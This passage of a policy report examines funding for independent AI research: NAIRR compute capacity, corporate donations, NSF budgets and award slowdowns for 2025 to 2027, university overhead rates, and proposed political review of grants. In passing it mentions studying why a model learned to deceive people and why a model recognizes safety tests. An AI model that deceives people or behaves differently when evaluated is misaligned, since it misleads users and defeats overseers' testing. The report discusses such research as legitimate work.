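New York began building its own cluster before NSF had this idea. Governor Kathy Hochul announced Empire AI in January 2024, with up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from universities and private donors such as the Simons Foundation. That total is about three times the combined funding for the NSF operations center and all the hubs. If it all went to GPU time at $2 an hour, it would pay for nearly three runs of 10²⁶ operations, but much of it has to cover a building, staff and several years of upkeep. Researchers at member institutions can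 use the machines, but those in neighboring states need a partner to get access.

California has passed a law to create a public computing cluster called CalCompute but has not funded it. Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, sets up a group to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027. That part of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it. Safe AI is one of the law's stated aims for CalCompute, which would make the cluster better suited to research on AI risks than the NSF hubs.

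Philanthropists may also provide computing. NCSA, the Illinois center that runs DeltaAI, announced in November that it had joined the Schmidt Science Computing Network, which is meant to expand computing for scientists (NCSA, 2026).

### Is it too small to matter at the frontier?

NAIRR is far too small to train frontier models. Dahan and colleagues list five federally supported systems with H100s or closely related GPUs, 1,360 in total. Running day and night, these GPUs would supply about 12 million GPU-hours a year, worth $24 million at $2 per GPU-hour. That would be enough for one training run of 10²⁵ operations, with some time left over, but a run of 10²⁶ would take almost six years. No team could have all of these GPUs, because other scientists use the same machines, some of them through ACCESS.

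The newest hardware would improve this considerably. According to Granted, one of the deep partnerships will give selected teams thousands of NVIDIA's GB200 GPUs at the supercomputing facility that TACC is building for NSF. If a team had 4,000 of them for a month, and each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the team would complete about 10²⁵ operations, which is within the range used to train models that companies still release. But that one experiment would use the machine for a month, and the team would still lack the companies' unpublished methods.

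In *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*, a report that NSF requested, the National Academies found that both the number of researchers who rely on shared computing and the price of the hardware are rising faster than public investment.

Granted disputes that NAIRR has been short of GPUs. It says the problem was that a researcher at a small regional university had no obvious place to apply, nobody to ask when a job failed, and no assurance that the program would last. This argument fits the figures on who becomes a user and is a fair defense of spending $35 million on support staff and a website. It is much weaker for a laboratory that wants to find out which part of a large model's training caused it to deceive people, because that laboratory already knows where to apply and would need more GPU-hours than all the country's academics now share.

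Most independent research on AI, however, does not need frontier-scale computing. Interpretability experiments, agent tests and controlled training runs on models with a few billion parameters fit within allocations that NAIRR can make. The program's size affects how many such studies can be done more than how good they are. If every project received 50,000 GPU-hours, the 12 million available each year would support about 240 projects.

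### Gifts from the companies under study

NAIRR also depends on donations from companies whose products its users may want to criticize. NSF lists dollar values for some of these donations, which total about $57 million. NVIDIA pledged $30 million and Microsoft $20 million, mostly in cloud computing. The total is about $23 million a year over two and a half years, nearly the same as the rental value of the federal H100s. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since companies set the value of their own gifts, but NAIRR would clearly be a much smaller program without the donations.

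Companies can withdraw these gifts or attach conditions. By September 2025, Michael and Middelkoop listed cloud computing from NVIDIA, Amazon and Google as "on pause", and Dahan and colleagues still listed it that way in January 2026. Anthropic pledged access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change, which would not help anyone who wanted to study Claude itself. OpenAI, by contrast, offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and the effects of AI on society. None of the donations on the list includes the internals of a closed model or records of how people use one.

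Suppliers also help decide who gets which resources, since each has a representative on the matching committee. A company could in principle steer its credits away from a project that might embarrass it, though there is no public evidence that any has. NAIRR partly guards against this by letting applicants who ask only for government-funded machines hide their proposals from the companies. This protects someone studying open-weight models on a federal supercomputer, but not someone who needs credits to test GPT or Claude, because the company supplying the credits has to see the request.

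NSF could replace the donated model access cheaply. OpenAI's contribution of $1 million for safety and related research equals a year's funding for five ordinary NSF awards. With that much cash, NSF could let researchers buy API time as ordinary customers, from any company and for any topic, though the companies would still control their terms of use and the number of requests they accept. Replacing the donated hardware would cost far more, but NVIDIA supplies most of it, and a chipmaker has less reason than a model developer to worry about what researchers find in Claude or GPT.

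## The National Science Foundation's budget, 2025 to 2027

NSF pays for much of the work described so far, including NDIF, half of OMAI, many of the shared supercomputers and the ordinary awards that support doctoral students. President Trump has twice asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress rejected the first request, and committees in both chambers have rejected the second. NSF still made 43% fewer awards in fiscal year 2026 than two years earlier, although Congress had given it only 3% less money.

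### Requests and appropriations

| Fiscal year | Step | Date | NSF total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Enacted | March 2025 | $9.06 billion ($8.83 billion usable) |
| 2026 | President's request | May 2025 | $3.90 billion |
| 2026 | Senate committee bill | July 2025 | $9.00 billion |
| 2026 | Enacted | 23 January 2026 | $8.75 billion |
| 2027 | President's request | 3 April 2026 | $3.96 billion |
| 2027 | House committee bill | 13 May 2026 | $7.00 billion |
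| 2027 | Senate committee draft | 12 November 2026 | about $8.83 billion |
| 2027 | Continuing resolution | until 11 December 2026 | no full-year total |

NSF's 2025 budget has two totals, one with and one without $234 million for building large facilities. Congress had labeled that money as emergency funding, but the president canceled it after deciding that it was not for an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service. NSF therefore compares later years with the lower total, $8.83 billion.

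Congress settled the 2026 budget almost four months late. The government shut down for 43 days in the autumn of 2025, and a continuing resolution then kept agencies open until 30 January, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). NSF's final budget was less than 1% below the funding available to it in 2025.

The 2027 request is nearly identical to the one Congress had just rejected. The president asked for $3.96 billion in discretionary funding, which Congress sets each year, and $900 million in a separate category for an Antarctic icebreaker. Some accounts therefore give the request as $4.86 billion, but the icebreaker money would not fund any research awards.

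The House committee's bill would cut NSF's budget by 20%. It would provide $6.44 billion for the research account, which would also cover science education because the committee accepted the president's plan to combine them. Research and education together received $8.11 billion in 2026, so their combined funding would fall by 21%. Comparing the new account with the 2026 research account alone, which received $7.18 billion, understates the cut as 10%. In its *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), COSSA thought the bill unlikely to become law.

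The Senate committee published its draft six months later. McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*, described a modest increase for NSF. The advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation, in *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, puts the figure near $8.83 billion, about 1% above 2026. Negotiations were still under way on 19 November, and Congress had not passed a full-year law by early December.

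The final number will probably be closer to the Senate's than to the president's. For 2026, the enacted amount was within 3% of the Senate committee's proposal. Widder (2026) argues in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that the appropriations committees kept defending NSF even as its standing in the executive branch collapsed. Widder has spent a career advocating for the agency and is not neutral, but the table supports the claim about Congress.

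### Is AI protected?

The administration calls AI a priority, and its 2027 request would cut AI less than most fields. NSF planned to spend $965 million on AI in 2025 and would spend $655 million under the request, a cut of 32%, while the agency's total budget would fall by 55%. AI's share of the budget would rise from 11% to 17%, but researchers would have $310 million less. Zhang (2026) points out in *Trump Proposes Deep Research Cuts, New Icebreaker for NSF* that NSF had just named AI and quantum information science as the two fields of highest strategic importance to the country. Funding for quantum information science would fall by 37%.

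The AI figure is also a poor measure of research into AI systems. NSF compiles it from programs across the agency and warns that it may overlap with other topics. A project that uses AI to design quantum hardware could count toward both fields, so adding up the priority areas would count some dollars twice.

NSF plans to spend much of the money on things other than studying AI, including school and workforce training, moving NAIRR beyond its pilot, automated laboratories, and new research institutes on AI for science and on AI combined with quantum technology. The plans also include fundamental research on about a dozen subjects, from robotics to computer vision. One of these, the "interpretability, control and robustness of AI-based decision-making", is closest to the studies in earlier sections, but NSF gives no separate figure for it.

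The request would cut the budget of NSF's computing directorate, which runs the main competition for academic computer scientists, by 63%, from $933 million to $346 million. This cut gives a better idea of what those researchers would face than the $655 million for AI across NSF. Even if the directorate spent its whole budget on AI, at least $309 million of the AI total would have to come from other parts of NSF, which mostly fund other sciences, education and product development.

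Under the request, about $96 million of the computing directorate's $346 million would go to research infrastructure, leaving $250 million for everything else. Future CoRe, the call for ordinary computing awards, offers up to $280 million a year. NSF could not run that competition at full size even if it dropped all the directorate's other research and teaching.

Congress is unlikely to appropriate so little, and an agency with $8.8 billion could spend far more than $655 million on AI. The House committee's report directs NSF to give priority to AI and quantum computing, and also encourages research on AI's effects on society. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* also supports AI research, alongside NSF's core programs. But this general support for AI leaves NSF to decide how to divide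 the money between people who study AI models and people who use them.

### How the same budget can fund fewer projects

Congress gave NSF exactly the same amounts for research and education in 2025 as in 2024. The number of awards nevertheless fell by 21%, from 10,937 to 8,647, according to data from Grant Witness, a group that tracks federal research awards. The share of proposals that succeeded fell from 26% to 19%. (NSF counts 7,400 awards for 2025 because it includes only those that went through a new competition, so the two series should not be mixed.)

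NSF can cause this by paying more of its awards in full upfront instead of in yearly installments. Suppose a program has $18 million a year and makes three-year awards of $200,000 a year. If it pays in installments, it can support 90 projects at a time and start 30 each year.

If the program switches to committing the full $600,000 for each new award at the outset, it can make only 10 new awards in the first year, because it still owes $12 million to the 60 projects it started earlier. In the second year it owes $6 million and can make 20. In the third year it owes nothing and can make 30 again. Over the first two years it starts 30 fewer projects than it normally would, a full year's worth, even though its budget stays the same.

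When NSF pays for a grant up front, the winning laboratory can promise a student three years of support without worrying about the next appropriation. The agency also starts each year with fewer commitments from earlier years, which makes it easier to change direction or absorb a large cut. An administration that keeps asking for a smaller NSF therefore has a reason to prefer up-front payment. Applicants in the first years after the change are worse off, including students who need a place then.

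It is hard to say how much of the decline in 2025 came from paying more years in advance, because the agency was also canceling awards and losing staff that year. In 2026, spending fell by 23% from the year before and the number of awards fell by 28%, so the average amount per award rose by about 7%, to just over $1 million. Paying more years in advance would raise that average, but so would choosing larger projects.

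NSF estimates that under the 2027 request it would make 2,100 research grants, 64% fewer than the 5,800 in 2025. The average grant would grow from $192,400 to $218,800 a year and last slightly longer, so its total cost would rise by about a fifth, from $577,000 to $700,000. If AI awards grew in size at the same rate, the 32% cut in AI funding would mean about 44% fewer awards.

Across all competitive awards, NSF expects that 8% of proposals would succeed, or about one in 13, compared with about one in five in 2025.

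### Cancellations and court orders

NSF can cancel an award before paying all of it. In April 2025 the agency terminated more than a thousand awards in two waves. It then canceled another 344 on the day the White House outlined its plan to cut the agency's budget in half, according to NPR's *Scientists reel as turmoil roils National Science Foundation*. NSF told NPR that those projects "were not aligned with agency priorities".

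The totals don't show how many of the projects concerned AI. That April, NSF had announced that it would end awards on diversity programs and on misinformation. Either category could include AI research, such as a study of whether a hiring model treats applicants unfairly or how readily a chatbot writes propaganda. Projects that trained a model or examined its activations were less likely to attract scrutiny, unless their proposals described the work in terms of diversity or misinformation.

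Harvard University sued after losing about 75% of its NSF research grants. In September 2025, a federal judge ruled the terminations illegal and permanently barred the government from taking similar action against the university (Garisto, 2026, *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*). The ruling protected only Harvard, which had the money to fight a long case. It dealt with action against existing grants, but an agency can do much the same damage by not making new ones.

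Internal documents that Garisto obtained show that NSF put a hold on new awards to Duke, Harvard, Princeton and Yale on 9 April 2026. Reviewers and program officers had approved 33 proposals from scientists at the four universities and their collaborators, but the proposals were stuck in the office that finalizes awards. They had waited there an average of 91 days, compared with about ten for everyone else's. The four universities had received 218 new grants in 2024, but only 13 so far in fiscal year 2026.

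The White House denied acting against the four, and NSF gave no explanation. Legal scholars told Garisto that the hold might violate the Harvard ruling. On 28 May, after Garisto's inquiries, NSF removed the notice for every university but Princeton and released a few grants. The direct effect on AI research was probably small, because about 85% of the stalled proposals were in mathematics, physical sciences and engineering, leaving about five proposals in all other fields.

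### A slow year

By mid-April 2026, more than halfway through the fiscal year, NSF had made 613 awards, about 20% of the usual number for that date in 2021 through 2024, according to Garisto's *NSF lags in grant awards and Trump again proposes deep cuts* (APS News, 2026). Garisto found the same trend in every directorate and attributes the slow start to the autumn shutdown and the White House's delay in releasing the agency's budget.

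NSF then sped up but still finished the year behind 2025. AIP's *The Week of Oct 5, 2026* (2026), citing Grant Witness data, reports 6,218 awards worth $6.4 billion, compared with 8,647 worth $8.3 billion in 2025. About 90% of the year's awards came after the middle of April. This timing is bad for students because American doctoral programs usually ask applicants to accept or decline offers by 15 April. A professor whose award came in August had already missed the chance to hire a student for that autumn.

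The low total was partly deliberate. NSF withheld $1.4 billion that Congress had meant for research, about a fifth of its main research budget, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026). AIP notes that the final figure could differ, since in August the White House budget office expected $1.7 billion to be left over. The $1.4 billion would pay in full for about 2,400 research grants of average 2025 size and length.

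NSF has two years to spend its research appropriations, so it did not have to return the unspent money to the Treasury. A spokesman said the agency had carried the money over to invest in priorities "aligned with broader administration initiatives". AIP cites a report in Nature that about $1 billion of it was for the Grand Research Challenges, a White House initiative. Some of the money may therefore fund awards in 2027, though probably for different projects and perhaps through different kinds of competition.

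Scott Delaney, a co-founder of Grant Witness, argues in *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026) that slow spending means "fewer scientists doing less science", whether the unspent money is delayed or lost. This seems right for a research group that has to let someone go in September, because a grant to another group a year later does not bring that person back.

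The National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, also started the year slowly but spent its whole budget for outside research. Noam Ross, Delaney's co-founder, told AIP that the contrast shows how much depends on the instructions Congress writes into its spending bills. The Senate's draft for 2027 would require NSF to release its funding calls on time, and the committee criticizes the agency for ignoring earlier limits on cuts to its directorates. The House version has few such protections. This difference may matter to researchers as much as the $1.8 billion gap between the two chambers' totals.

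### Core programs and X-Labs

NSF also moved money between programs during 2026. Mervis reported in *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say*, first published in *Science*, that the agency was cutting hundreds of basic research programs by 20% to 30% or more. According to an internal memo of 18 June, the budget of one unit in the mathematics and physical sciences directorate had fallen by 30% from about $260 million. Some units did not learn their budgets until then, five months after Congress passed the appropriation, and program managers held back awards while they waited.

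Mervis's sources suspected that NSF wanted the money for X-Labs, which it had announced in May. The $1.5 billion initiative would give perhaps half a dozen independent teams of researchers, engineers and entrepreneurs up to $300 million each over six years. NSF declined to comment on the link.

The size of the cuts suggests that X-Labs can't fully explain them. *TIP Was Sold as an Addition* (Widder, 2026) compares NSF's plans for 2024 and 2026, two years in which Congress gave the research account exactly the same amount. Six directorates, including computing, lost a combined $860 million, or 16%. The Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which helps to turn research into products and runs X-Labs, gained $283 million. Spread evenly, the X-Labs money would come to $250 million a year, enough to account for most of TIP's gain but less than a third of what the six directorates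 lost. Widder traces most of the rest to polar programs, support services and activities that cut across the agency.

In its final agreement for 2026, Congress said that no directorate should fall more than 5% below its 2024 level. According to Widder's figures, all six fell further than that, with losses of 40% in the social sciences and 27% in biology. Eos, the news magazine of the American Geophysical Union, wrote that NSF appeared to be defying Congress's instruction.

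Unlike ordinary awards, X-Labs are also funded through contracts that pay a team as it reaches agreed milestones, and the usual rules for NSF grants do not apply. This arrangement suits a team building something it can describe in advance, but it is a poor fit for a laboratory studying why a model behaves strangely, because the laboratory can't promise to find the reason by a set date.

Money moved to TIP is also less likely to reach universities. Colleges and universities receive about 80% of NSF's research and education funding, Widder notes, while the law reserved 41% of TIP's 2025 budget for small businesses. Some of those companies do research, but few would have a commercial reason to publish an unflattering study of a product they use or sell.

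### The administration's case and its critics

NSF's leaders describe the changes as a better way to use limited money. The 2027 request concentrates funding on fields that the administration considers important to the economy and national security, and is meant to turn more discoveries into products. It cites the agency's regional innovation program as evidence that public money can attract private money. NSF invested $135 million in nine regional groups over two years, and companies, nonprofits and local governments promised them more than $1.5 billion. However, promises of matching money are weaker evidence than results, and some partners might have invested anyway.

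The administration also says it wants to fit awards to the research. NSF's August 2026 calls offer over $1.5 billion for foundational research and encourage both longer awards and quick, small ones. This money is separate from the X-Labs budget, which is the same size. NSF plans to test whether changing the length of awards, the speed of decisions and the method of review leads to better science. Few funding agencies have tested their own practices this way, and the results could be useful under any administration.

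One can reasonably argue for large teams in AI research in particular, because a three-year award of $192,400 a year can't pay for the engineers who keep NDIF running or for training a family of open models. An X-Lab at the top of the range would receive $50 million a year, more than three times NSF's average yearly contribution to OMAI. At $2 per GPU-hour, $50 million would buy two or three training runs of 10²⁵ operations. If NSF chose a team that trained large models to study them, and let it publish everything, X-Labs could do more for independent research at that scale than hundreds of ordinary awards. NSF has not said it will fund such a team.

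The same $50 million would also pay for 250 awards of $200,000. Most of the studies described in earlier sections fit within awards of that size, and in such work nobody knows beforehand which idea will succeed. An agency that funds 250 groups can accept most of them being wrong. Julia Phillips, a former member of NSF's governing board, told Mervis that discovery research is "also the basis for any new technology" and that the shift shows a total lack of understanding of how science is done.

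Critics also worry about students. NSF estimates that under the 2027 request it would support 13,000 graduate students, down from 40,200, and 1,000 postdoctoral researchers, down from 4,500. Its budget for graduate fellowships would fall by 43%. NSF hopes companies will help pay for fellows in return for their work on sponsored research. That could keep some students in science, but a student whose stipend comes partly from an AI company is in a weak position to investigate that company's models.

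The clearest measured result so far is that fewer projects have begun. Congress has kept the NSF's total budget close to its old level, but this did not protect individual researchers in 2025 or 2026. Larger and longer awards may eventually produce better science, and the new August calls may reach many small groups. Some criticism goes beyond the current evidence, such as Grawert's (2026) warning in *The Cost of the Trump Administration's Attacks on Research Funding* that cuts could set technology back by decades.

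### What is known about research on AI systems

No public figure shows how much NSF spends on understanding AI models, as opposed to building them or using them in other sciences. The 2027 request gives AI totals for 2025 and 2027 but leaves 2026 blank, so readers can't tell whether NSF spent more or less on AI in 2026, when it withheld $1.4 billion.

The available evidence suggests fewer awards. The computing directorate is one of the six that fell more than 5% below their 2024 level, and by April 2026 it was making awards as slowly as the rest of the agency. If Future CoRe had cut its planned 400 to 600 awards a year by the same proportion as NSF's total fell between 2025 and 2026, it would have made about 110 to 170 fewer. Only some of those would have gone to people studying AI systems, and NSF may have protected AI projects by cutting other computing research more.

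Studies of how people use AI are probably at greater risk. Psychologists, economists and sociologists do much of this work. Under the 2027 request, NSF would close the directorate that funds them and move only the grants that match the administration's priorities to other parts of the agency. The Senate committee rejects the closure. The House bill does not address it, although the House committee, in its report, asks for research on AI's effects on society. Widder reports that NSF's leaders have already told staff they will dissolve the directorate.

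A researcher could make a better estimate from NSF's public records of individual awards. They would have to read the abstracts to identify projects that investigate an AI system, because a search for "artificial intelligence" would also find chemists who use AI to design molecules. They could then compare the number and value of those projects from year to year. Counting published papers would be easier but would reveal a change much later. The average research grant lasts three years, so many of the AI studies that universities published in 2026 began with money that NSF had awarded before the cancellations.

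## Overhead rates and political review of federal grants

A university's overhead rate affects how much computing a researcher can buy with a federal award, and whether renting GPUs is cheaper than owning them. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to limit the rate to 15%. In 2026 it proposed rules that would give political appointees more control over which grants agencies make and how long they last. Neither the cap nor the new rules was in force in early December 2026, although agencies had begun to adopt parts of the rules on their own.

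### How a university gets its rate

A direct cost, such as a student's stipend, belongs to one project, while indirect costs, or overhead, support many. Under the Uniform Guidance, the government-wide rules for federal grants, a university calculates its overhead rate by dividing a year's indirect costs for research by the direct costs that count toward its "base". A university with $110 million of indirect costs and a base of $200 million would have a rate of 55%.

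Federal negotiators, usually from the health department or the Office of Naval Research, check the overhead figures and agree on a rate that normally lasts several years. Since 1991, administration has been limited to 26 percentage points of the rate, while the share for buildings and power is uncapped. Other agencies generally have to accept the negotiated rate. A small nonprofit that has never negotiated a rate can charge 15%.

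At a 55% overhead rate, an agency pays $155 for a project with $100 in direct costs, if all of those costs count toward the base. Overhead is therefore about 35% of the total, not 55%.

The overhead base includes salaries, supplies, travel and services. It excludes tuition and equipment, which the Guidance defines as items that last more than a year and cost at least $10,000 (universities may set a lower threshold). The equipment exclusion makes sense because buying a $200,000 machine takes little more office work than buying a $20,000 one. Cloud computing and API fees normally count as services, so they carry full overhead, though some universities waive it for cloud computing.

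### Renting GPUs or owning them

Suppose a grant has $500,000 of direct costs, including $200,000 for computing, and everything else counts toward the base. The researcher can spend the $200,000 on cloud services or on a GPU server:

| | Cloud service | GPU server |
|---|---|---|
| Direct costs | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Costs that carry overhead | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Overhead at 55% | $275,000 | $165,000 |
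| Total grant at 55% | $775,000 | $665,000 |
| Overhead at 15% | $75,000 | $45,000 |
| Total grant at 15% | $575,000 | $545,000 |

At a 55% overhead rate, renting cloud computing instead of buying a $200,000 server adds $110,000 to the cost of the grant. NSF limits the total size of its awards, so the researcher often has to absorb the difference. A fixed award of $665,000 would cover the server but only about $129,000 of cloud computing.

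Overhead also changes how long a laboratory has to use a server before buying it costs less than renting. The machine with eight H100s that Khandelwal and colleagues priced at $250,000 in 2024 would cost $16 an hour to rent at $2 per GPU-hour. Without overhead, buying becomes cheaper after about 21 months of constant use. Overhead on the rental shortens this to 19 months at a 15% rate and 14 months at 55%. A laboratory that needs GPUs for only a few weeks a year would spend less by renting at any of these overhead rates.

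These figures leave out the cost of running the server, which the university pays. A server like this draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour it could use nearly $9,000 of electricity a year. It also needs cooling, floor space and someone to fix it. A cloud company includes all of these costs in its price. The university collects overhead on cloud computing but not on its own server, so it has to cover the server's running costs from the overhead on salaries and other expenses.

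A 15% rate would make renting more attractive by cutting its extra cost from $110,000 to $30,000. The university would also receive $45,000 in overhead from the server version of the grant, instead of $165,000, to pay for power, space and staff. It might then charge laboratories to house their machines, or refuse to take them.

Researchers who test closed models can't avoid overhead by buying a server, because they can't buy one that runs Claude or GPT. If a university spent $320,000 on API fees to repeat the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's tests eight times, overhead would add $176,000 at a 55% rate or $48,000 at a 15% rate. An allocation from NAIRR avoids overhead because no money passes through the university. At the 55% rate, computing time worth $100,000 could replace $155,000 of grant money.

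### The 15% cap in the agencies and the courts

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced the first cap in February 2025, a 15% rate that would have applied to existing grants as well as new ones. The Department of Energy followed in April, NSF in May and the Defense Department in June. NSF's version covered only new awards to universities.

The administration argued that more of the money should go to research itself, and that private foundations pay universities much lower rates. With $7.75 million, an agency could fund ten of the cloud grants in the example above at a 55% rate, or 13 at 15%. But laboratories would cost just as much to run, so universities would have to cover the difference from tuition, donations or state funding, which would be hardest for those with small endowments. Many universities already spend more on administration than the 26 points they may charge for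 it, so a 15% rate would not cover even their administrative costs. Foundations also often let grantees charge directly for things that federal agencies treat as overhead, so their stated rates understate how much of these costs they cover.

Universities, their associations and state governments sued, and federal judges in Massachusetts ruled against all four agencies, mainly because the Uniform Guidance lets an agency depart from a negotiated rate only in limited circumstances and with a documented reason. The agencies had bypassed that process by setting a single rate for every university. Congress's annual spending laws had also forbidden changes to how NIH pays overhead since 2018. An appeals court upheld the NIH ruling in January 2026.

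Congress has continued to resist the cap. The temporary spending law of November 2025 kept the ban on changing indirect cost rates, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, proposed new grant rules in May 2026 but left the system for negotiating rates unchanged. OMB cited Congress's request earlier that year for more analysis before any change, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *OMB Proposes Significant Revisions to the Uniform Guidance for Grants and Agreements*.

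Negotiated rates therefore still apply, and in December 2026 there was no public sign that any of the four agencies was using a 15% cap. The current stopgap mostly continues funding under the "authority and conditions" of the 2026 spending laws (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*, 2026), but it lasts only until 11 December.

In an August 2025 order on grants, President Trump told agencies to favor institutions with lower indirect cost rates when proposals are otherwise equal. Research!America (2026), which lobbies for medical research, notes that OMB's proposal includes an instruction on indirect costs in its section on choosing among proposals, presumably to put this preference into the rules. Even without a cap on rates, a university could then lose a close competition because its expensive buildings raise its rate.

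### The universities' alternative

University associations responded to the cap with a plan called the FAIR model, for Financial Accountability in Research. Kelvin Droegemeier, President Trump's first-term science adviser, led the work in 2025. The plan would replace the single negotiated rate with charges easier to trace to a project. Each budget would show the costs of doing the research, the support the project needs (such as laboratory space or safety reviews) and a share of the institution's general running costs. Universities that couldn't afford this detailed accounting could use a simpler version based on fixed percentages.

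This model would probably suit AI research better than the current system. A project with its own GPU server could pay for the server's power and part of an engineer's time, while one that rented from a cloud company would not have to pay for a machine room it never used. However, universities would need to track these costs, and total overhead might not fall. Congress would also have to decide whether it wanted to lower the cost of research or make the charges clearer.

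### The 2025 order and the 2026 rule

The same August 2025 order, Executive Order 14332, also told OMB to rewrite the Uniform Guidance, according to Jenner & Block's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul of Federal Grant Rules*. The new guidance is to require that political appointees review all discretionary grants and calls for proposals, and that every grant include a clause letting the government end it for convenience. Discretionary grants, whose winners are chosen by an agency, include nearly all research awards.

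OMB published its proposal on 29 May 2026 with 41 other agencies, including NSF and DOE, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). Before an agency made an award, a senior appointee would have to check that the project was consistent with the law, the agency's priorities and the national interest. Awards would have to "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *OMB Proposes Extensive Reformation of Federal Grant Regulations*, 2026).

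Scientists would still review proposals, but political appointees could not routinely defer to them. NSF reviewers have only ever given advice, and program officers can already recommend a project that a panel ranked lower. The new step would have an appointee formally decide on each award after the scientific review.

Agencies would also get more power to end grants early. They can already end a grant that no longer fits their priorities, and OMB's *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) presents the new text largely as a clarification. But an agency could also end a grant simply because it decided that the work was no longer in the government's interest, and the researchers would have no right to appeal. COGR, AAU and APLU (2026), three associations that represent research universities, point out that agencies could end a whole class of awards at once this way, even if the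 researchers had done everything they promised.

The proposal would also bar grant spending on diversity programs that violate discrimination law, on promoting "gender ideology", and on supporting theories of disparate-impact liability, under which a practice can be illegal because it harms one group more than another, even if nobody intended the harm. It would prohibit most federally funded collaboration with certain foreign countries and entities, although an agency head could allow exceptions and researchers could still use other money for such work.

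Some of the changes would help researchers. OMB encourages agencies to make awards for several years at a time, and to ask for short statements of interest before full proposals when they expect many applicants. That could spare professors some of the weeks they now spend on proposals that fail.

### The arguments over political control

OMB argues mainly on grounds of accountability that the president's appointees should make sure grants serve the public, since voters elect the president and those appointees run the agencies that spend public money. It says that federal grants have grown enormously while oversight has lagged, and that the previous administration used grants to promote its political goals. The government has also long been able to end contracts for convenience, and nobody has to accept a grant whose terms they dislike.

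Some of OMB's evidence is weak. It cites a 2024 Senate committee report as finding that more than 10% of a sample of just over 3,000 NSF grants went to questionable projects on diversity and similar subjects, and that these projects received more than $2 billion. That would mean around $6 million per questionable grant, roughly ten times the average NSF research grant. The report, by Republican staff, actually flagged about 3,500 of some 32,000 grants. Even if all of those grants were mistakes, it would not follow that appointees need to review the other 90%.

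The comparison of grants with contracts is also doubtful. Potomac Law Group's *Major Overhaul Affecting Federal Grant Recipients* argues that grants are fundamentally different from purchases. If the government cancels an order for trucks, the supplier can try to sell them to someone else, but a university can't sell an unfinished three-year study, and the student working on it may lose two years of progress toward a degree. COGR, AAU and APLU warn that the uncertainty would make it harder to admit graduate students and plan research centers.

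OMB also faces a legal objection because it wants to turn the Uniform Guidance into a regulation with force of its own. By its own terms, the document is guidance, which agencies adopt through their own regulations. Greenberg Traurig notes that nobody had previously read OMB's legal authority as allowing it to bind grant recipients directly.

OMB's proposed grants rule drew about 497,000 public comments. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* calls this a clear rejection, though the number alone doesn't show how many people were opposed. OMB has said little about what the rule would cost. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, an appeal from an association of biologists, says the office admitted that it could not estimate the cost.

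### Congress's temporary block

Congress stopped the rule in the stopgap law that now funds the government. The House's first version, described in the House Appropriations Committee's *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027 Section-by-Section Summary*, did not mention the rule. The Senate added a ban on it and passed its version 90 to 6 in August. The House accepted that version 370 to 48 on 1 September, and the president signed it the next day, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

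The enacted text, like the Senate's August version, bars OMB from issuing or finalizing the rule, or a substantially similar one, through 11 December 2026. Congress did not cancel the August 2025 order, which still applies to agencies. The text also does not clearly stop agencies from adopting parts of the proposed rule themselves, and AIBS reports that some are doing so. NSF had included several of the proposed provisions in its own draft guidance, but after reading thousands of comments it removed those that were based only on OMB's proposal.

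As of 7 December, Congress had not agreed whether to extend the ban. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, and some House Democrats supported an extension, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation. If the ban expires, OMB can publish a final rule when it is ready, but the rule generally could not take effect for at least 30 days, so the earliest likely effective date is in January 2027.

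In October, Roll Call's *Lame-duck effort brewing to protect NIH grantmaking* (2026) reported that senators from both parties had also discussed a longer-lasting limit on White House influence over grants. Their proposal concerned medical research, so it might not help computer scientists who depend on NSF.

### Which AI studies are at risk

Research on misinformation has already lost federal money; NSF said in April 2025 that it would end awards on the subject. OMB's proposal also lists "AI-powered social media censorship tools" among its examples of waste. A team testing how well language models detect false claims would have good reason to expect opposition from an appointee, even if it aimed to show that such tools make too many mistakes.

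The effect on fairness research is harder to predict. A researcher who tests whether a hiring model rejects more women than men is measuring a disparate impact. The proposed ban covers support for disparate impact as a theory of legal liability, so, read carefully, it would allow the measurement. But a cautious university might advise the researcher to drop the topic or find private money.

The limits on foreign collaboration could affect researchers who study open-weight models, because many of the best ones come from Chinese companies. Downloading a public model and studying it on an American computer doesn't seem to count as collaboration, but working with Moonshot's engineers to find out why Kimi recognizes safety tests might. If it does, the researcher would need an exception or other funding.

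Political review could also help some independent research. NSF's 2027 budget request includes interpretability research, so an appointee might well approve a study of a model's internal calculations. The administration has objected to "woke AI", so it could be interested in outside tests of chatbots for political bias. But review could make research less independent if researchers learned which conclusions the government wanted to hear. They might then avoid studying a model that a federal agency was using, or a company that the president favored. This is a prediction, and nobody has yet measured how researchers behave under the rule.

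Political review would probably also add to the delays that already make it hard to study current models, because even uncontroversial projects would have to wait for an appointee's approval.

The risk of early termination would give laboratories another reason to buy hardware. A university normally keeps a server bought with a research grant, so a professor who bought one in the first month could still use it if the agency ended the project in the second year. A professor who had planned to rent GPUs over three years would lose the unspent part of the budget. Neither professor could pay a student's third-year salary in advance.

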